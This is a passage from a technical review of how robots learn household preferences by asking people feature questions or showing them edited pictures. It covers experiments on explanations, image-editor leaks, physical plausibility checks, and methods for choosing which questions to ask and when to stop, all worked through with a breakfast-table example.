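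Each participant went through three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In the *unguided* condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In the *rollout* condition, it first carried the mug in the way it currently estimated to be best, so the person could see what was wrong. In the *explanation* condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. The method normally detects this feature from how much it varies between demonstrations, but here the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right one.

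The robot then learned a new reward function, the score it uses to choose between movements, from both the old and new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues measured how much its chosen movements improved or worsened according to the true objectives, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best movements.

| Condition | Change in the robot's performance | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
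|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation condition improved the robot. Its difference from the other two conditions was significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about 4% of the range.

Most of that difference came from how the learning program weighted the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, it assumed that people had paid attention to the feature the robot had just named, and weighted the new demonstrations accordingly. In the other conditions, it weighted all demonstrations equally because it had no information about what people had attended to. When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting from the explanation condition, the change in that condition fell to −0.017, about the same as in the others. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, explanation still did best,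 but not significantly (p ≥ 0.183 for every comparison).

So the main benefit of naming the feature was that the robot knew what the person's next demonstrations were about. This is a real advantage, because the robot could not legitimately get this information in the other conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the demonstrations themselves improved. After an explanation, participants did vary their demonstrations more on the features the robot had not named, as if they had relaxed about those, and they nearly always reported emphasising the one it had named. After watching the robot, they often picked the wrong feature to correct.

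Merker and colleagues also expected explanations to reduce workload and participants to prefer them, but the results supported neither prediction. Workload scores did not differ significantly. They attribute this to the task, since people guided the same arm through the same movement in every condition. Five participants preferred the explanation and five the rollout. One who preferred the rollout liked "seeing the path the robot thought was best", while one who preferred the explanation liked hearing exactly what the robot was unsure of. With 12 people choosing among three options, about eight or nine would have had to agree for a preference to show up clearly, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

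This study is often the closest thing to a test of words against pictures, but it doesn't compare two questions. The robot never asked whether the distance to the laptop mattered, because everyone already knew that it did. The rollout showed the robot's mistake, which might have involved any of the four objectives, rather than an altered version of something the person had made. As an extension, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations.

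In both studies, people who only watched a robot behave badly often misjudged which feature was responsible. A second video with one change helped in one study, and the feature's name helped in the other.

### Questions about words

Other work has robots ask questions in words alongside another way of getting information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a car learned people's driving preferences by showing them two trajectories and asking which they preferred. In one version it also asked about features. In an in-lab study, the extra questions gave better results in the same number of rounds, and participants thought them useful even though they meant more work. But each round with a feature question also collected more information, so better results were to be expected. A comparison with equal time, or an equal number of answers, would help more here.

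*Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes AmbResVLM, a vision-language model that clears up ambiguous instructions by asking the user questions in words before the robot moves. The model takes an instruction such as "place the cup on the tray" and an image of the scene, and predicts whether the instruction could mean more than one thing. If there are two cups, it asks which one the user means and finds that cup in the image.

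On real robots, AmbResVLM had an average success rate of 97.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best baseline. The tests covered three tasks in four kinds of scene, with 20 attempts at each combination. Most of the improvement came from scenes where the user wanted a different object from the one in the training demonstrations, such as a yellow cup when the robot had learned with a blue one. In those scenes, the baseline failed every time on two of the three tasks because it could not learn which object the user wanted. Any reliable way of telling the robot, in words or with a picture, would have helped.

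AmbResVLM was much worse at knowing when to ask. On images from a real office and kitchen, only 48% of the instructions it flagged as ambiguous really were, and it caught 78% of the ambiguous ones. In simulated scenes, the figures were 52% and 97%. Chisari and colleagues used a balanced set of ambiguous and clear instructions. If the balance was exact, a system that always asked would be right 50% of the time and catch every ambiguous instruction, which is about as good as AmbResVLM in simulation and better on the real images. Chisari and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to ask when in doubt, which makes users do more work than necessary. The model interpreted replies correctly 75% of the time on the real images, but they did not study how participants felt about the questions.

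These questions also concern a different kind of uncertainty. A user already knows which cup she means when she gives an instruction, but she may never have thought about whether the colour matters. People could be good at answering one kind of question and poor at answering the other.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares people's answers to a plain variant query with their answers to a plain feature question about the same task to see which are better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, describe both kinds of question for a robot learning to pour water. To learn how a pour can end, the robot can take up a position and ask, "Can pouring end in this configuration?", or it can ask, "Does height matter at the end of pouring?" They use the two together. If height does not matter, the robot can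 try a very different height next, and if it does, the robot should try heights close to the ones it has seen. But no people took part in this example, and the answers are the ones Cakmak and Thomaz expected a teacher to give.

A direct test would have to separate two differences. A variant query shows a picture where a feature question uses words, and it asks about one value where the feature question asks about all of them. The question "Can the mug be green?" has the narrow scope of the variant and the words of the feature question, so an experiment could use all three:

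| Question | Form | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the table with a green mug: "Is this still ready?" | picture | one colour |
| "Can the mug be green?" | words | one colour |
| "Does the mug's colour matter?" | words | every colour |

If people judge the picture more accurately than they answer "Can the mug be green?", the picture helps. If they do better on both than on "Does the mug's colour matter?", the hard part is considering every colour at once. Each person should get only one of these questions per feature, because she would probably try to keep her answers consistent. The experimenters could give her pictures for some features and words for others, then swap them for the next person.

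The experiment would need more participants than most studies so far have had. If people answered one question correctly 79% of the time and the other 90% of the time, researchers would need about 170 independent answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. They would need more answers if each participant gave several.

Researchers would also need to know the correct answers. Peng and colleagues knew them because they assigned the goals. To test people's own wishes, researchers could instead watch what people do. For example, a researcher could lay the table with the green mug a week later, leave the room and see whether the woman sits down to breakfast or goes to the cupboard for the red one.

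Speed would matter as well as accuracy. An answer can provide at most 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate and 0.28 bits at 20%. A question with the higher error rate would therefore have to take about half as long, including the time to ask it, to provide as much information per second. Questions in words have the advantage in speed as long as the robot needs time to make each picture.

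## Can image generators make variants that are fit to ask about?

An edited photograph is the easiest way to ask about the breakfast table, because nobody has to find a green mug or tip over a full one. But the robot can learn from the woman's answer only if it knows exactly what she judged. The picture must include the change the robot wants to ask about and alter nothing else she cares about. The scene must be possible on her table, and she must be able to see the details in question. If any of these conditions fails, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer.

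| What is wrong with the picture | Example | Her answer | What the robot wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | The robot asked for a white cloth, but the cloth is still blue | yes | A white cloth is fine |
| Something else changed too | The mug is green, and its handle now points left | no | Colour matters |
| The scene is impossible | An open mug lies on its side with the coffee still in it | yes | A full mug may lie down |
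| She can't see the detail | The mug hides its own handle | yes | The handle's direction doesn't matter |

### An old warning about artificial examples

In 1992, Baum and Lang tested a program that learned by creating its own examples and asking people about them. It did so badly that many researchers decided such questions were useless in practice. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. People had to do something harder than label the strange pictures the program produced, though later accounts usually say that they could not label them.

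The program had to learn to tell two digits apart, such as a 5 and a 7. It started with one picture of each and used the blends on the straight line between them. Halfway along, every pixel has the average of its two values, so the picture looks like a 5 and a 7 printed on top of each other. Somewhere on the line the 5 turns into a 7, and enough of these turning points determine the rule that separates the digits. In the original algorithm, a person would have labelled one blend after another as the program repeatedly halved the line to find each turning point. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes at that, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on one that seemed to be at the edge of recognisability.

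Three ordinary learning programs, given extra labelled digits instead of clicks, all did better. So did a rule that used no clicks and placed the boundary midway between the two starting pictures. Only a boundary with a random orientation did worse. Baum and Lang suggested that the question lay outside the range of human competence.

Bary objects that finding the boundary between two digits is an unintuitive task, that other questions would suit people better, and that the algorithm made no use of additional ordinary examples. These objections are fair, and a green mug on a table is easy to recognise, unlike an image halfway between a 5 and a 7. But a robot could end up asking the same kind of question. If it looked for the exact shade at which a red mug becomes too orange, or kept halving the range of positions to find the acceptable limit to the centimetre, the woman would also be judging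 images that are hard to classify.

One response was to keep a learner's questions close to real examples. Awasthi and colleagues proposed this in 2012 as *local membership queries*. An *r*-local query differs from an example the learner has received in at most *r* features, so a single edit of the photographed table is a 1-local query. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that allowing one more change always gives the learner more power. For example, revealing the rule that the mug of coffee must be upright or lidded takes two edits.

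Bary proved that even 1-local queries make it possible to learn some rules that would be hard to learn from examples alone, given an assumption about how the examples arise. In an experiment on judging the sentiment of tweets, people gave extra information in a way that resembled such queries, and the program did better with fewer examples. Both results concern lists of features and words, not images. Removing the cloth is one change on the robot's list, but an image generator has to fill in the wood underneath, redraw the shadow and lower the mug slightly, so the variant can still look odd.

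### When an edit changes more than it should

Suppose the robot asks an image generator for a green mug. The generator always produces one, but in 20% of its pictures it also damages a relevant feature, for instance by turning the handle to the left, and the robot doesn't notice. The robot starts with even odds on whether colour matters, and the woman answers without mistakes. If colour matters, she is certain to refuse. If it doesn't, she refuses 20% of the time because of the handle. After a "no", the probability that colour is irrelevant is

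0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/6

With a clean edit, it would be zero. A "yes" still settles the question, as it did when the robot's arm set the mug down half off the cloth. Leaks do much more harm if the robot started with a low probability that colour matters.

| Pictures with a harmful leak | Colour irrelevant after a "no", starting from even odds | Same, if colour had a 10% chance of mattering |
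|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 40% | 29% | 78% |

At a 20% leak rate, a surprising refusal comes from the leak more often than from the colour. If she also refuses a second, separately generated picture, the 1 in 6 chance that the colour doesn't matter falls to 1 in 26, but only if the leaks are independent. They may not be, because a generator that tends to draw mugs with the handle on the left may do so in both pictures.

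Leaks also weaken the case for changing many features at once. When each of the six features had a 10% chance of mattering, a clean picture with all six changed gave the robot almost 1 bit, while a single edit gave 0.47. If each change leaks 20% of the time, independently of the others, the picture with six changes is clean only 26% of the time. At that leak rate, six changes give 0.14 bits, a single edit gives 0.21, and two changes give the most, 0.24. An editor that makes all six changes in one pass may leak less, but the robot would have to measure that before relying on large combinations.

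The generator can also make the opposite mistake and leave the feature unchanged. If the mug stays red in 10% of the pictures, and nothing else goes wrong, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that colour matters when the person answers "yes". Checking the pictures before asking about them helps with both faults. In the first example, a program that caught three quarters of the leaking pictures and discarded no good ones would reduce the 1 in 6 chance to 1 in 18.

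### The best-looking editor is not the most useful one

No one knows how often current generators leak in household scenes, or whether the leaks affect things people care about. The closest measurements come from researchers who use generated pictures as goals for a robot. Chatterjee and colleagues ranked generators by the quality of their edits and by how often a robot succeeded with their pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led the quality rankings, but in the robot test they fell behind SGE-Goal, the researchers' own system, which adapts a much smaller open editor.

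| Source of the goal picture | Success on one step | Success on five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture of the result | 73.6% | not run |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| The open editor before adaptation | 50.3% | 2.6% |

An overall quality score had a rank correlation of only about 0.67 with the robot's success, compared with about 0.9 for whether the image showed the right object in the right place. The quality score also ranked the leading generators in the wrong order.

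SGE-Goal works in three steps. It marks the region of the picture where the object is now, predicts the region where the object will be, and then draws the new picture with both regions as a guide. During training it pays a penalty for changes anywhere else:

L = (1/n) ‖ (Î − I₀) × (1 − M) ‖²

Here Î is the generated picture, I₀ is the original, *n* is the number of values in the picture, and M is a mask that is 1 inside either region and 0 outside. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so only differences outside the two regions count. Without the predicted final region, success on one step fell from 73.1% to 60.1%. Without either region, it fell to 50.7%, close to the editor's starting rate.

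A robot that makes query images could use the same formula as a test. It knows which object it means to alter, so it can mark the regions itself, measure how much the rest of the picture changed and discard the picture if it changed too much. To change only a mug's colour, it could copy every pixel outside the mug from the original photograph. Moving the mug is harder, because its shadow should move too and may fall outside the marked regions. Masks also can't detect unintended changes inside the marked regions, such as a mug's handle turning when only its colour should change.

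Chatterjee and colleagues blame the collapse over five steps on stray changes that pile up when each generated picture becomes the starting point for the next. Gemini's results fit that explanation, because five independent steps with a 63.3% success rate each would all have succeeded about 10% of the time, more than twice the rate the robot achieved. The robot in the kitchen should therefore make each new variant from the original photograph. If the woman has already accepted the green mug and the moved spoon, it should request both changes again in one edit instead of editing the picture she accepted.

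These results also need care because they measure how well a robot's policy could use the pictures. SGE-Goal's pictures scored far lower on realism than those of the large commercial editors. This hardly affected the policy, but a person might reject a breakfast table because the mug looks like plastic. SGE-Goal can also disturb nearby objects more than an editor that changes little, which is a problem if the spoon lies next to the mug. In a second simulator, built to match real robots more closely, Gemini succeeded in 12 of 96 attempts (12.5%) and SGE-Goal in 10 (10.4%). That difference is too small to rank them, and neither test used a physical robot.

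Some policies tolerate pictures that look quite unlike their own view. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained one on 14,600 hours of robot data and 45,900 hours of first-person video recorded by people. It adapted its movements to different goal pictures without retraining. Before further training, it succeeded 30.5% of the time over 20 tasks on real robots, against 20.0% for a version trained without the human video. After further training on robot data, it could also follow pictures of human activity. So a robot's success with a picture doesn't show that the picture is a clean edit, because the robot may have ignored a flaw that the woman would notice at once.

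Their recipe for goal pictures suggests a sensible order of work, because it ties the task to the particular scene before editing the image. For the breakfast table, that means telling the editor to recolour "the red mug on the blue cloth, to the left of the spoon" rather than just "the mug".

### Pictures of impossible tables

An edit can contain the right change and still show something that could never happen. In *VerifLM*, Chen, Chen and Chou (2026) prompt an image generator to move or turn only one object in a photograph, for example to hang a mug on a rack. Typical faults in the results are a shifted camera view, an object with a new shape, a rack or stand that has moved, and contact between objects that looks right but is physically impossible. In one picture, the generator lengthened a branch of the rack.

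VerifLM uses the picture as a first guess. It estimates the mug's position relative to the rack, which cancels out any shift of the whole scene. A vision-language model then judges which directions and rotations look wrong and lists conditions for a good result, such as which objects must touch and how far the mug may slide. A program tries many nearby positions in a physics simulator. In most cases it lets the mug settle under gravity, and it rejects the position if the mug drifts too far or overlaps another object by more than 0.6 millimetres. The model picks the best of the remaining positions.

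On nine tasks with 24 trials each, positions taken directly from the edited pictures met the success criteria in 84 of 216 trials (39%). With the refinement, 160 trials succeeded (74%). The gain varied by task, with successes rising from 19 to 22 for placing a mug on a plate and from 0 to 13 for placing two plates in a stand. Goal-VLA, an earlier system in which a vision-language model revises faulty pictures before the robot uses them, succeeded in 102 trials. The systems differ in other ways too, but the gap fits Chen and colleagues' view that looking at a picture is not enough to tell whether what it shows is possible.

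The 39% doesn't mean that 61% of the pictures were impossible, because the software also makes mistakes when it estimates depth and position from each picture. A person looking at the picture skips that step and wouldn't mind a mug two millimetres too far to the right. The breakfast table is also mostly an easy case, closer to a mug on a plate than to plates in a stand.

Physics matters more when the arrangement depends on support or fit, like a lid on a mug. The robot can then start its pictures from scenes that are stable in a simulator, as Kulick and colleagues' robot did with real cubes. It should also show the woman the arrangement after it has settled in the simulator, rather than the generator's first version, so that her answer applies to a table the robot could lay.

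The check relies on a model of the objects, so errors in the model can make the check wrong. When VerifLM reconstructed the objects from a single camera view, it tested every position in 27 simulated worlds with slightly different sizes, weights and friction. A real arm then succeeded in 130 of 216 trials, compared with 92 when VerifLM used one simulated world. With ready-made models of the objects, the arm succeeded in 155. The checks also cover only contact, overlap, drift and relative position. They would detect a mug floating above the table, but not that the coffee in an overturned mug should have spilled onto the cloth.

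### Write down the question before drawing it

Even a flawless picture of the goal shows only one way a task can end well. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a program doesn't account for this. The paper's own program decides whether a simulated kitchen robot has completed a task, such as placing a mug under a coffee dispenser. It writes a list of conditions for success from the instruction, then refines the list using a photograph of the starting scene and then a generated picture of the goal. At the end, it compares the list, not the generated picture, with what the robot's cameras show.

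People judged 6,500 of the robot's attempts as successes or failures, and the program's verdicts agreed with theirs as follows.

| How the program used the generated picture | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 87.89% | 18.01% | 7.81% |
| To write the conditions only | 96.83% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
| To write the conditions and to judge the result | 90.42% | 13.26% | 6.91% |
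| To judge the result only | 83.26% | 13.95% | 18.77% |

A second person relabelled 1,000 of the attempts and agreed with the first 95.4% of the time, so the best version agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The program rejected more than five times as many real successes when it could see the picture during judging. Lyu and colleagues think the program penalised valid results that differed from the picture, and that the picture drew attention away from the real camera images.

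A robot that asks variant queries can use this separation to check its own pictures. Before generating a picture, it lists what the picture should contain: the mug is green, its handle points right, the spoon is to its right, and the cloth is blue and lies underneath. A separate program then compares the finished picture with that list. If the list came from the picture, the program would approve whatever the generator had drawn. The robot should also store the woman's answer as a list, because if she accepts a picture in which the mug is green and the light happens to be softer, she hasn't asked for softer light.

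Automatic checks of this kind make mistakes. Most of PROVE's 206 remaining errors involved appliances that should have switched on or doors and lids that had to close properly, where the evidence was a brief event, a hidden contact or a gap of a few millimetres. Some leaks on a breakfast table are just as small, such as a lid that no longer sits quite flat. The list of checks can also be too short. The simulator's built-in check accepted a mug lying on its side under the dispenser because it tested only whether the mug was near and the robot's hand had let go. Across all 6,500 attempts, the built-in checks agreed with people only 69.09% of the time.

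Overlapping features cause a different problem, since changing one changes another by definition. Akbulut and colleagues tell the language model that proposes edits to leave out redundant features and any feature that a combination of others can produce. A robot could apply the same rule when it lists its questions.

### Has anyone asked people about edited goals?

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no system that shows users edited pictures of their own goal and records whether each one still counts as success, though it did find work on parts of such a system. A complete one may exist outside that literature, for example in a commercial product.

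People have judged edited goal pictures against written instructions, but not against their own wishes. Chatterjee and colleagues had people annotate 278 cases to test their automatic scoring program. Each case consisted of an original picture, an edited picture and an instruction. The program agreed with the annotators 91.7% of the time. The annotators could say whether a drawer was open, but they had no reason to say whether they would have wanted it open.

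In other projects, a person changes the scene and the robot draws the conclusions. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot's movement stays fixed while a person rearranges the objects around it. As with a single-edit variant, only the moved object differs, so only that object can explain why she prefers the new arrangement. But she chooses what to change, so the robot learns nothing about features she never thought of changing.

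*ImageInThat* (2025) lets users instruct a robot by editing pictures, and the system also proposes edits. If the user selects an orange, it might suggest the sink or the bowl as a destination, and it can offer possible next steps to choose from. Choosing the bowl doesn't tell the robot whether the sink would also have been fine. Asking for a yes or no on each picture instead would make it a system for variant queries. The edited pictures can also be hard to interpret. A user can drag the orange on top of the bowl but not inside it, and may then be unsure whether the robot has understood.

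*CIVIL* (2025) asks people to mark the features that influence them while they demonstrate a task, without showing them altered scenes. It assumes that people know which aspects of the task matter to their decisions. Peng and colleagues' pilot gives a small reason to doubt this, because its five participants did no better than chance at picking out the relevant features.

Image generators already make such pictures for other purposes. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) prompts an image editor to alter a picture of one step in a robot's task so that the picture no longer matches the instruction and the task fails. The prompt suggests recolouring an important object (turning a red apple green, for example), replacing it or hiding it, and requires the result to look natural. These edits could nearly serve as variants to ask about, but the prompt assumes that each change makes the task fail, which is what a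 person would have to be asked. A green apple does not satisfy "put the red apple in the bowl", but somebody who only wanted fruit in the bowl would accept it.

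## Which features should the robot ask about, and when should it stop?

So far the breakfast table has had six features. A real table might hold ten objects, each with a colour, a place and a direction, which makes 30 features. If each had a 10% chance of mattering to the woman, the robot would need at least 14 yes-or-no questions on average to find out which ones do, however well it chose them. Few people would answer that many, so the robot needs a way to choose which features to ask about.

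### Features that varied while she was teaching

Merker and colleagues look for that reason in the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature keep it steady, so a feature that varies a lot from one demonstration to the next is probably one the person was not attending to. For each feature *i*, their robot computes the variance over *n* demonstrations,

σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ ( φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ )²

where φᵢ(τⱼ) is the feature's total value in demonstration *j* and φ̄ᵢ is its average over all of them.

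Some features naturally vary more than others, so the variance is hard to interpret without a comparison. Merker and colleagues simulate many movements under made-up preferences, some of which count the feature and some of which ignore it. They use the variances in the two groups to estimate how much spread to expect when a person attends to the feature and when she does not. Both sets of variances roughly follow a chi-squared distribution, which makes the probabilities easy to calculate.

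Suppose the spoon's position typically varies by 3 cm (one standard deviation) for people who attend to it and by 6 cm for people who don't. Over ten mornings, the woman's spoon varies by 5 cm, which is about 23 times as likely if she was not attending to it. A spread of 3 cm would have been about 17 times as likely if she was attending to it.

The robot compares whole sets of features in the same way. For each set that the person may have neglected, it calculates

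P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | feature *i* neglected or attended to)

and chooses the most probable set. Eight features give 256 sets, and each further feature doubles the number. (If the starting probabilities also treat the features separately, the robot can decide each one on its own, and the person's patience runs out long before the computer's.) The product assumes that the variances are independent, although Merker and colleagues point out that real features are often correlated. A spoon that always lies beside the mug will wander whenever the mug does.

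From odds of 23 to 1, the robot can infer only that she was not attending to the spoon, which could be neglect or indifference. More photographs taken in the same way can't separate the two, so the robot has to draw her attention to the spoon. Merker and colleagues' robot does this by naming the feature and asking for new demonstrations. If she now puts the spoon in the same spot every time, she cares about its position, and if the position still varies, she doesn't. A variant query could also separate neglect from indifference, using one picture of the spoon on the other side of the mug.

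Low variance can mislead too. The cloth is blue in all ten photographs, perhaps because she owns only one cloth. If the simulated reference assumes she has cloths in many colours, the robot will conclude that she insists on blue. If it assumes she has only one, the colour never varies whether she cares or not, and the photographs tell the robot nothing about her colour preference.

Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup, with the same four relevant features as in their user study with a real arm. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more about the features the robot asked about. The robot learned faster when it asked about features it had detected as neglected than when it asked about random ones. This held for each of the four features alone and for all six pairs, though the advantage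 varied between pairs. The results came close to those of a robot that was told from the start which features the teacher had neglected.

Questions about height above the table helped the least. The robot already scored well on height before it asked, because movements that satisfied the other three features also kept the cup low. So the robot does not always need to ask about a feature that matters to a person, even if she neglects it.

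### Readings of the example that disagree

A robot can also wait to ask until its uncertainty affects what it is about to do. *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection* (Franzese, Celemin and Kober, 2020) presents a method for this called LIRA. In its example, a person guides a robot's hand to a cup on a coaster. The person may have meant the cup or the coaster, but the hand goes to the same place either way as long as the cup stays on the coaster.

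LIRA records where each movement ended relative to every object in view, which gives one reading per object. It then removes the readings it can rule out by itself. With several demonstrations, it keeps the readings whose end point varied least. If the hand closes on an object and then carries it, the movement before the grasp was probably aimed at that object. An object in the robot's hand cannot be the landmark for its own destination.

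In a new scene, LIRA works out where each remaining reading would send the hand and groups the readings that lead to nearly the same place. If there is only one group, the robot moves without asking. If there are several, it goes to the place with the most readings and asks whether it is correct. If the answer is yes, LIRA discards every reading outside that group; if no, it discards the group and the robot tries the next one.

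On the breakfast table, the mug stands on the cloth, just left of the spoon and 30 cm from the table's edge. The robot might have to keep the mug on the cloth, beside the spoon, or 30 cm from the edge. On most mornings the usual spot meets all three conditions, so the robot has nothing to ask. One day the cloth has slid to the right. The usual spot is still beside the spoon and 30 cm from the edge, but it is no longer on the cloth, so the robot holds the mug there and asks the user if this is the right place. If she says yes, the robot can rule out the cloth. It still doesn't know whether the spoon or the edge matters, but it doesn't need to know until the spoon moves.

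The person can answer by saying right or wrong, by pushing the arm towards the correct place, or by moving the robot's hand all the way there. A push also rules out every reading that lies in the opposite direction, and moving the hand all the way identifies the correct reading at once. In the user study, people answered by pushing, and if nobody pushed within a time limit, the robot took that as a yes. People could therefore agree by doing nothing, but in a kitchen, if the woman is looking at her phone, the robot may permanently discard the correct reading, because LIRA assumes every answer is correct.

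Twelve engineering students taught a real robot arm to stack three pairs of boxes. They used LIRA and a comparison system that picked a reading at random and needed a new demonstration whenever it was wrong. LIRA cut the teaching time by at least half and never stacked a box in the wrong place. The students also rated it less demanding on all six questions of a standard workload questionnaire. A new demonstration took about two minutes, while the push used to correct LIRA took about one second, so much of the time saved comes from the quicker correction. To test whether LIRA chooses good moments to ask, the study would have needed a comparison system that also accepted pushes but asked at other times.

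The robot's list of readings must also include the correct one. Someone may want a cup halfway between the spoon and the cereal box, a position that no single object explains. Franzese and colleagues therefore add a reading for every pair of objects, which means 45 more readings for ten objects. In one trial with an enlarged fruit box, the robot tried the right edge and then the left before it reached the middle, where the person wanted the cucumber.

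### Questions that change the plan

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, begin with the robot's possible plans. To turn off a switch in another room, a robot must either dirty a carpet, or open a door and push a box aside. It doesn't know which of these its owner would mind, and it must not change anything without permission, so it asks questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?" These feature queries are about what the robot may change, and don't require the owner to judge an altered scene.

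A feature is worth asking about only if some plan the robot might follow would change that feature. This rule can exclude the question that would teach the robot most about the person. Suppose this morning the red mug is in the dishwasher and somebody's laptop is on the left side of the table. The robot can put a green mug on the right, or move the laptop and put the green mug on the left. The table below gives the robot's estimates for four questions.

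| Question | Chance of yes | Information in bits | Plans that need a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the handle point the other way? | 0.5 | 1.00 | none |
| May the mug stand on the right? | 0.6 | 0.97 | green mug on the right |
| May the laptop move? | 0.6 | 0.97 | green mug on the left |
| May the mug be green? | 0.7 | 0.88 | both |

The question about the handle provides the most information, but the answer would not affect what the robot does. Either plan can keep the handle as it is in the photograph. The question about the green mug provides the least information and is the best one to ask first. If she says no, both plans are dead and the robot can stop after one question. If she says yes, it asks about the right side, and then about the laptop only if it has to. On average this takes

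0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.98 questions

A robot that always asked the most informative question next would need 3.84 questions on average, even if it stopped as soon as the plans were settled, because it would ask about the green mug last.

The robot stops in one of two situations. Either she has allowed everything that some plan would change, or she has forbidden at least one change in every plan, and the robot then reports that it can't do the job. To choose questions that bring it closer to both, Zhang and colleagues list the plans and also the smallest sets of refusals that would block all of them. Here a refusal of the green mug blocks everything, and so do refusals of both the right side and the laptop. A question's score is

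P(yes) × (share of blocking sets that a yes removes) + P(no) × (share of plans that a no removes)

The green mug scores 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, the right side and the laptop score 0.5 each, and the handle scores zero.

The kitchen case follows an example in the paper, where four features give two plans. The best order takes 1.7 questions on average, while a robot that focuses on the plan most likely to succeed needs 2.24. The simple score can also choose badly. In a version of the example where permission for two of the features is unlikely, it leads to 2.71 questions when 2.09 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues offer a second formula that handles that case and needs a little more computing. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, both formulas came close to the best possible number of questions. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The simulated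 owner always answered correctly, and each permission was independent of the others.

If a home robot waits to ask a question until its plan depends on the answer, it may ask at a bad time. It would ask about the green mug on the morning the red one is dirty, when the woman may be in a hurry or asleep. It could instead estimate how often each question is likely to come up and ask the common ones in advance. The red mug may be in the dishwasher one morning in four, so the robot would ask about the green one early. It would not ask early about turning the handle the other way, because nothing on the table will ever make that necessary.

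### What she thinks goes without saying

People leave some wishes unstated because they believe they will come true anyway. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2026), Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues describe a tourist who asks a robot for a route to a museum and looks forward to passing through the city centre on the way. She doesn't mention the centre because she thinks every route goes through it, but the robot knows that the metro doesn't.

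Their method considers the different ways the user might picture the world. For each, it finds the places or situations that every route to the goal must include, and treats them all as possible unspoken wishes. It then works out which combinations of these wishes the robot can satisfy. If one plan satisfies them all, the robot follows it and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks whether a particular wish is necessary, beginning with those that no plan could satisfy. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order never leads to extra questions. The robot stops when a single plan satisfies everything the user might still want, or when no plan satisfies what the user has already confirmed.

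The cloth on the breakfast table is a wish of this kind, and she may never think to mention it. As long as the robot can put the cloth out, it doesn't have to find out whether she cares. It needs to ask only when the cloth is in the wash.

In simulated mazes of 64 squares, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every possible unspoken wish. In a grid of the same size divided into four rooms, both robots averaged 3.2. One preparation step took about five minutes of computing, even in worlds this small.

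Tulli and colleagues also asked 54 people online which of two robots they would buy. One asked a single question chosen by the method. The other asked about every location or action, which took 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office scenario. The robot with one question was chosen by 37 people (68.5%). The preference was clear for the tour guide (20 of 28 people) but could have been chance in the office (17 of 26). The choice was hypothetical, and participants did not compare one question with two or three. The remaining 17 people chose the robot that asked about everything, so not everyone sees extra questions as a drawback.

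### Features that a language model removes

A language model can shorten the list of features before the robot calculates anything. In another simulation, Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant features, the cup's distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the task description and all eight features, and asked which ones a typical human would consider necessary. The robot then ignored the rest. Without this step, it would have wasted questions on the distance to the fork, since a feature nobody cares about varies as widely as a neglected one.

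With the filter, the robot again did as well as or better than one that asked about random features. But the simulated teachers had no preferences about the four added objects, so the filter could not remove anything they cared about. The experiment therefore shows how the filter helps with a typical user, but not how it might hurt with an unusual one. A food photographer might care what colour the cloth is, but the filter would keep the robot from asking because a typical person doesn't.

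Removing a feature gives it a zero probability of mattering, which no evidence can raise. If the robot gives the cloth's colour a 2% chance of mattering, later answers can still raise that probability. Suppose she answers wrongly 10% of the time and refuses a table with a white cloth. The probability rises to about 16%, and a second independent refusal brings it to 62%.

ALGAE, a contrastive method from Peng, Li and colleagues, instead uses a language model to add a feature to the list when the person's demonstration differs from what the robot would have done. A feature that the model overlooked at first can therefore be added later, if the person's behaviour reveals it. If the blue cloth is on the table every morning and the robot puts it there too, there is no difference for the model to explain.

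A variant query can check several of the language model's guesses at once. Suppose the model marks five features as irrelevant, and each has a 2% chance of mattering. A question about one of them provides only 0.14 bits of information. A single picture with all five changed provides about 0.46 bits, and if the user accepts it, the robot can drop all five with some confidence. This assumes that extra changes never repair a spoiled table and that the picture has no unintended changes.

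### How many questions people put up with

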